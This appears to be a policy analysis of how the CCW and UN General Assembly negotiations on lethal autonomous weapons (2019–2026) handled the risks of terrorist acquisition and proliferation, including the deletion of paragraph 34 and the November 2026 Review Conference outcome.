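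Opponents of a treaty, including India, Israel and the United States, called it counterproductive because they expected benefits from the technology. Two other objections concern proliferation more directly. The main producers might not join, and an armed group that builds weapons from commercial parts would ignore the treaty. The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines suggests that these objections are only partly right. China, Russia and the United States never joined it, yet the open trade in such mines almost stopped, although armed groups continued to make improvised ones. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise do more to limit factory-made weapons than home-made ones.

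Both supporters and opponents of a treaty worried about its effect on civilian technology. The United States wrote that governments should not restrict research on autonomy merely because somebody could use the results in a weapon, and gave driverless cars and medical diagnosis as examples of technology that could be affected. Alessandro Candeas, a director at Brazil's foreign ministry, wrote in *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020), published by the ministry's foundation, FUNAG, that Brazil wanted a protocol that balanced security needs and technological progress with humanitarian aims. Developing countries have a further reason for caution, because wealthier suppliers could use a non-proliferation rule to decide who may buy sensors, chips and software, and could favour their allies.

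In its 2019 critique, Article 36 separated the worry that a weapons treaty would accidentally ban computers and algorithms from the worry that transfer decisions would be politicised. It considered the first implausible, noting that the protocol on blinding lasers had not held back civilian lasers. It took the second more seriously but said that careful drafting could deal with it. Such drafting is easier for finished weapons than for their components. A rule against selling an armed drone to a militia barely affects civilian trade, whereas a rule on tracking software would affect film crews and rescue services. The more a government controls components to prevent proliferation, the more likely it is to conflict with principle (j), which protects peaceful uses.

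States at the September session agreed that limits should apply to the use of autonomous weapons, not to the technology, and that the GGE should look for ways to prevent misuse. This position protects civilian research but gives little support to controls on components, which take effect before any misuse occurs.

Some campaigners argue instead that a large, open market for autonomous weapons would help terrorists even if no government intended to arm them, because mass production lowers prices and puts weapons into many poorly guarded depots. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers predicted that an arms race would make autonomous weapons as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles, and that terrorists would then buy them on the black market. The rifle comparison works well for finished weapons but is less convincing for small drones,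 which armed groups already buy from civilian suppliers. A ban on weapons that select their own targets would also leave factories free to make drones with terminal guidance.

### Working papers and GGE reports, 2022 and 2023

In 2022 the GGE's mandate was to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". States submitted ten working papers that year, listed in the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed principles and good practices without treaty force. The American commentary had already taken this approach, offering good practices on several principles. Eleven states, most of them Latin American, submitted a draft Protocol VI to the CCW.

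The GGE could agree on very little because the options before it ranged from a treaty to no new measures. Its 2022 conclusions retained the phrase "relevant ethical perspectives" from the introduction to the 2019 principles and confirmed that states are responsible for internationally wrongful acts involving the weapons. They do not contain the words "terrorist", "proliferation" or "risk assessments". This was partly because delegations were spending their limited time on IHL and human control, the subjects of the main dispute over a treaty. Disagreement alone does not explain the omission, since every delegation had accepted (f) and (g) three years earlier.

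Pakistan, which in 2013 had been the first state to call for a ban, submitted its own proposal for a legal instrument in 2023. It wanted the CCW to address the weapons' effects on regional and international security as well as IHL. The same year, the United States and its partners turned their good practices into draft articles, with a title that expressly based them on IHL. This made (f) harder to include, since IHL mainly governs how parties fight and has far fewer rules about who may own a weapon. The ICRC does argue that the duty to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions forbids supplying weapons to a party expected to use them for violations, but that rule concerns the recipient's likely conduct and doesn't cover the risk that someone else will steal the weapons.

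The GGE's 2023 report was more substantial than the previous one. It said that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and should train the people who use it. Principle (g) calls for risk-reducing measures of this kind, so the report kept part of that principle in a more specific form. But these measures mainly govern what a lawful user does with a weapon. A limit on targets helps against a thief only if it is built into the weapon and the thief cannot remove it.

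### Proliferation in the General Assembly

The concern about spread reappeared in the UN General Assembly, where, unlike in the CCW, no single state could block a text. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, its first on autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. India and Russia were among the four states that voted against it. China, Israel, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, all of which make or supply armed drones, abstained.

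The resolution's preamble expresses concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and proliferation, including to non-state actors. The term "non-state actors" is an improvement on "terrorist groups" in (f), and it meets Article 36's objection to that label. But the text is weaker than (f) in another respect, because it only expresses concern about proliferation.

The resolution also asked the Secretary-General to collect views from governments and others, including states that are not party to the CCW. The resulting report, A/79/88, came out in mid-2024 and lists the spread of autonomous weapons to non-state armed groups among the security concerns that governments raised, alongside arms races and escalation. The report shows how widely governments shared this concern, but their replies were statements of policy and added little evidence about how likely terrorists are to acquire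 such weapons. In the report, the Secretary-General repeated his call for a binding instrument by 2026 that would prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with IHL, and regulate the rest. That proposal, too, was mainly about control and lawful use.

### National weapons policies

A government could have applied (f) and (g) without a treaty by writing them into its own procedures for buying weapons. The US Defense Department's directive, revised in January 2023, is the best-known national policy on autonomous weapons and comes closest to doing this. It requires realistic testing. For most weapons that select and engage their own targets, it also requires senior officials to review the weapon before development begins and again before the armed forces receive it. These requirements match most of the cycle in (g) and are stricter than the principle because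 officials can refuse approval.

The directive only partly matches (f). It still requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cyber-security in proportion to the harm that unauthorised interference with a weapon could cause. These requirements cover the non-physical safeguards in (f) and make a captured weapon harder to exploit. For foreign sales, the directive refers officials to the department's existing procedures on technology security and the disclosure of military information. It sets no separate test for the risk that an autonomous weapon will reach terrorists or prompt the buyer's neighbours to buy weapons too.

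In 2023 the United States also launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which dozens of other governments endorsed. Its measures include legal reviews, testing, training, oversight by senior officials and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These measures bring more governments close to principle (g), but they concern how a state's own armed forces use the technology and do not address its acquisition by others.

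The directive doesn't cite the CCW principles, and they probably weren't the source of its safeguards. The first version, from November 2012, already contained the anti-tamper requirement, the senior reviews and the rule on foreign sales, seven years before states endorsed (f) and (g). The EU's criterion on diversion to terrorists is even older. So an American or European official assessing the sale of a loitering munition in mid-2024 had to consider several of the risks in (f), but under rules that predated the principle.

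## What became of the two risks in the talks of 2024 to 2026

In late 2023 the CCW's parties asked the GGE to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" on LAWS, leaving open whether the instrument would be a treaty. They also asked it to build on its earlier conclusions, which include the guiding principles, so delegations could carry (f) and (g) into the new text and make them more specific.

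The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the work from 2024 and kept a rolling text, a draft that his team revised as delegations commented. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists several revisions, and those from September 2025 all concern the first part, which describes what a LAWS is. That month Brazil read a statement in which 42 states called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

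### What the draft of December 2025 kept

Delegations entered the last year of talks with the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December. Its wording was provisional, pending consensus on the whole text. It does not contain the words "terrorist" or "proliferation", and it has no provision on guarding weapons or protecting their software from hackers.

The draft does cover armed groups as fighters, because it applies IHL to every party to a conflict, in civil wars as well as wars between states. It also requires states to prevent and suppress violations "by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction". A government could treat this duty as a reason to keep autonomous weapons from a militia that is likely to misuse them. But the duty concerns unlawful conduct, and a group that has only bought or stolen a weapon may not have broken IHL yet.

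| Matter | Principles (f) and (g), 2019 | Rolling text, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition by terrorists | States should consider the risk | No provision |
| Proliferation | States should consider the risk | No general provision |
| Physical and cyber security | States should consider safeguards | No provision |
| Stockpiling and transfer | No provision | States shall refrain, but only for weapons that cannot be used lawfully |
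| Testing and training | Covered only by the general call to mitigate risks | Specific measures, including realistic simulations |
| Period covered | Design to deployment | The entire life cycle, "as applicable" |

The fourth paragraph of part III came closest to principle (f). It says that states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. They could keep or transfer a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy these afterwards. This is a prohibition, whereas (f) only calls on states to consider the risks. The paragraph also covers stockpiling and transfer, which (f) does not mention.

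The paragraph was narrow because its test concerned the weapon and not the recipient. The loitering munition in the earlier export example recognises armoured vehicles, and an army could use it lawfully against tanks in open desert. The manufacturer's government could therefore approve the sale of 500 to a buyer whose depots lose weapons to theft, or to one that arms militias, without breaching the paragraph. The paragraph would still have had some value against weapons that attack any person they detect, which are very hard to use lawfully and well suited to a massacre. If it had kept states from making them, nobody could have stolen them from those states.

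Principle (g) fared better, as Part IV turns its general call for risk assessment into a list of measures. States should review a weapon's legality, and repeat the review after any change that significantly affects how the weapon selects targets. They should test the weapon, train commanders and operators, and act against both bias in the data and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Part V adds understandable controls and clear instructions to reduce "the risk of unintended engagements".

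An official can check a project more easily against the measures in the December draft than against (g). But (g) did not specify which risks states should assess, so a conscientious government could include theft and copying. The draft's measures mainly address mistakes and unlawful attacks by the weapon's rightful owner. Under one of them, states should make sure that they can deactivate a weapon in time, or that it destroys or disables itself. This could also help with (f), but the draft includes it as a means of human control, as many of the 2020 commentaries had done.

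The events around the talks had a similar focus. The 2026 sessions page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes a March briefing on how states buy military AI. Acquisition is one of the two activities that principle (f) covers. The page describes procurement as the stage at which governments specify how people will work with a weapon, review its legality and seek assurance that it performs properly. The description of the briefing does not mention who else might obtain the weapon. During the August session, UNIDIR ran four workshops on scenarios with questions about IHL.

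This focus is defensible because every kind of weapon can be stolen or resold, export law already deals with both, and a group with ten days of meetings in 2026 had to choose its subjects. But the argument is weakened by the fact that several of the main producers never joined the Arms Trade Treaty, so the CCW was one of the few places where they might have accepted a common rule on transfers.

### The ICRC's warning about weapons that target people

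The chair, Robert in den Bosch, turned the rolling text into a draft report in July 2026. The ICRC responded in August with its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which raised both of the risks in principle (f). It called for particular caution about proliferation, including outside armed conflict, and about "the potential use of such weapons for criminal or terrorist purposes". It added that states and armed groups might acquire, modify or misuse the weapons in ways that make violations worse.

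These warnings concerned only autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC wanted to ban. They were the last of its three arguments, after the arguments that such weapons would probably strike civilians or surrendering soldiers and that police forces might adopt them. The ICRC based the warnings on "experience with other weapons" but named no cases, so the paper adds little evidence about how likely terrorists are to acquire autonomous weapons.

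Of the measures in the 2026 talks, the proposed ban would still do the most to reduce the risk in (f). Small cells have the most to gain from autonomy, and they would need weapons that recognise people. The ICRC's wording would forbid states to develop these weapons as well as use them, so groups would have fewer finished models to steal and fewer tested programs to copy. The ban would not stop a group from retraining vehicle-recognition software to recognise people, or from adapting a civilian program that follows people.

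The ICRC also asked the GGE to restore a limit from earlier drafts, under which autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would protect civilians from users who obey the law, but it would affect armed groups only indirectly, by reducing the number of models that states produce for attacking other targets.

According to the ICRC, the July draft called for the operation of a LAWS to be traceable and explainable, which could also help investigators. If manufacturers built in a secure log to comply, an inspector who recovered a weapon might learn whether a person or the software had picked the target. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya never established this for the Kargu-2.

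### The deletion of paragraph 34

On the morning of 3 September, with a day and a half of the session left, in den Bosch circulated a revised draft without the July draft's paragraph 34. According to a machine-made, unofficial transcript (United Nations, 2026), the chair explained that the paragraph had attracted a lot of attention and gone through many versions. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied treaty language, the chair said, but "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. The chair therefore removed the paragraph and said the matter might return in future negotiations.

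This was almost certainly the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. Austria said that it had "contained manufacturing and other issues", and the numbering also fits. The ICRC's paper places the ban on weapons with unpredictable effects at paragraph 32 of the July draft. In December that ban was the second item of part III, and manufacture and transfer was the fourth, which would have been paragraph 34 in July. The paragraph changed often, so its July wording may have differed from December's.

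The chair did not say which delegations had objected to "shall". The explanation was about legal force and did not suggest that transfers were unimportant. The verb was probably not the whole problem, because firm language survived elsewhere. The next day Turkey listed at least six paragraphs that used "must" and said it understood them to reflect existing law. Delegations could accept "must" for rules on the use of weapons because they already agreed that IHL governs use. They had no such agreement on manufacture and transfer, where a state's duties depend much more on which treaties it has joined.

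Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, but none of them made its support conditional on restoring the paragraph. Brazil expected future work to settle the issue, and Belgium called the revised text far from perfect but acceptable as a compromise. Switzerland had already warned that any further deletion could cause the whole package to fail. Reopening the question of transfers would have invited other states to reopen the paragraphs on human control, which mattered more to most supporters of a treaty.

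Armenia made the request closest to principle (f). Its delegate recalled the importance Armenia attached to the responsible transfer of military technology with autonomous functions. The delegate would have welcomed a reference in the revised draft to the risks of transfer and "possible diversion", and asked the group to consider these risks in future. Armenia had a direct interest in the subject because Azerbaijan had used imported loitering munitions against Armenian forces in 2020.

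Restoring paragraph 34 in its December form would not have met Armenia's request, because the paragraph dealt with weapons that are unlawful whoever holds them. Diversion concerns lawful weapons that reach the wrong holder. The paragraph would not have affected exports to Azerbaijan either, because an army can use a loitering munition lawfully. To meet the request, a clause would have to make exporters examine the recipient, as the Arms Trade Treaty does.

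The deletion therefore removed little practical protection. Its larger effect was to deprive later negotiators of an agreed starting point on transfers of unlawful weapons, which they could have extended to cover sales to unreliable buyers. It also went against the ICRC's August paper, which had listed the prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34 among the parts that the GGE had to keep.

### The set of elements

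Delegations kept negotiating until the evening of 4 September, when the GGE adopted its report by consensus. The report's conclusions include the set of elements. Another United Nations transcript records that in March the chair had also considered putting the elements in an annex, as the GGE had done with the guiding principles. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not reflect all the progress states had made but was enough to start negotiations.

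The parts of the text that derive from (g) remained largely intact during the final week. On 3 September Armenia welcomed the draft's legal reviews and its safeguards on reliability and bias. The wording on legal reviews also became stronger, which was a gain for (g) but not for (f). The December version had said that states "should" conduct the reviews, whereas Turkey counted the draft's paragraph on them among those with "must".

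The new description of LAWS may matter more for the spread of these weapons. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!, quotes paragraph 25 of the report, which covers weapons and technical parts "operating together" if they can find, choose and fatally attack a target without a human operator stepping in. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, in den Bosch stressed that a system's capability decides whether it fits the description. The GGE had considered and rejected proposals based on a weapon's design purpose or primary function.

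This approach suits a rule on proliferation because a manufacturer could not avoid the rule by advertising a drone with both piloted and autonomous modes as a piloted weapon. The buyer, or whoever takes the drone from the buyer, could switch it to autonomous mode. A test based on purpose might not have covered a weapon like the Kargu-2.

Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated. Sari argues that "operating together" is looser and might cover sensors and data-processing systems merely because they could supply data for an attack, while the chair maintained that the meaning was the same. If Sari is right, a future transfer rule based on paragraph 25 could extend to components and software, which spread more easily than finished weapons. Such a rule would also increase the danger to civilian trade that worried the United States and Brazil in 2020.

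Drones with terminal guidance probably remain outside the description of LAWS. The chair distinguished weapons that decide what to attack within a category of targets from weapons directed at a specific group that the attackers have picked, such as a particular formation. Only the first kind is clearly a LAWS. An instrument with this scope would therefore leave out the kind of autonomy that most armed groups have the strongest reason to want.

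Before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the elements do not create new legal obligations or change existing ones. It read each "must" as applying to a state only to the extent that the state already had that obligation. France had made a similar point the day before, reminding delegates that the text was not a treaty and that they had no mandate to negotiate one. Turkey also opposed using the GGE's work as a step towards a binding instrument. Turkey was right that the elements leave legal obligations unchanged, so a state that exports a LAWS has the same duties after September 2026 as before.

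Turkey added that nothing in the report should restrict legitimate research and industry or require states to share source code or training data. Keeping source code secret supports principle (f) by guarding against copying, but it also makes it harder for other governments to check whether an exported weapon contains the locks that its manufacturer promised.

### The General Assembly vote

The General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, had kept proliferation in its texts while the GGE was drafting. In the preamble of its 2025 resolution, the Assembly expressed concern about proliferation, "including to unauthorized recipients and non-State actors". "Unauthorized recipients" is broader than the "terrorist groups" of principle (f) because it covers diversion to anyone, including another government. The same states were often active in both forums, so the omission from the December draft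 does not mean they had stopped worrying about the risk.

On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. A year earlier, 156 states had backed a resolution that asked the GGE to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025).

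Only five governments openly opposed negotiations in the vote, but it is unclear how many would accept limits on their own exports, because the call was for talks on an instrument and left its contents to the negotiators. Three of the five, the United States, Russia and Israel, are major arms exporters, and any rule on transfers would be much weaker without them.

### The Seventh Review Conference

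The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the GGE's work. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed a mandate to negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028, with fifteen days of talks a year. A group of seven countries wanted it finished in 2027. Midway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign's own count, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, was well above the 70 or so states that had backed the elements in September.

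*You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts, from reports by Politico and NPR, that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week. Delegations continued informally to get around the veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany suggested an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. In the last hours, Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their demands because they feared leaving with nothing.

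The parties reached a deal on 21 November. They will "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems under international humanitarian law, and the experts are due to report in 2028. According to Politico, the decision does not call for binding rules, so the result could be a protocol or a set of voluntary guidelines. The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome.

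The reference to IHL makes it easier to include measures based on (g), since testing, training and legal review all help a state to fight lawfully. It makes (f) harder to include but does not rule it out. The CCW's own protocols on mines and blinding lasers restrict transfers, and supporters of a similar clause can also cite the duty to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, whose export rules already require an assessment of the risk of diversion to terrorists. EU member states can still propose such an assessment.

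Even if the experts produce a protocol in 2028, it is very unlikely to receive the twenty consents it needs before 2029, and armed groups are adopting drones faster than that.

The argument over paragraph 34 is likely to return because the instrument's legal status is still undecided. States could agree more easily on a transfer clause in a voluntary instrument, where "should" would be acceptable, but an exporter could ignore it. A binding instrument would normally use "shall", and the states that rejected that word in September would have a stronger reason to object. To deal with terrorist acquisition, a new clause would also have to be broader than the old one, covering lawful weapons and requiring the exporter to judge the buyer.
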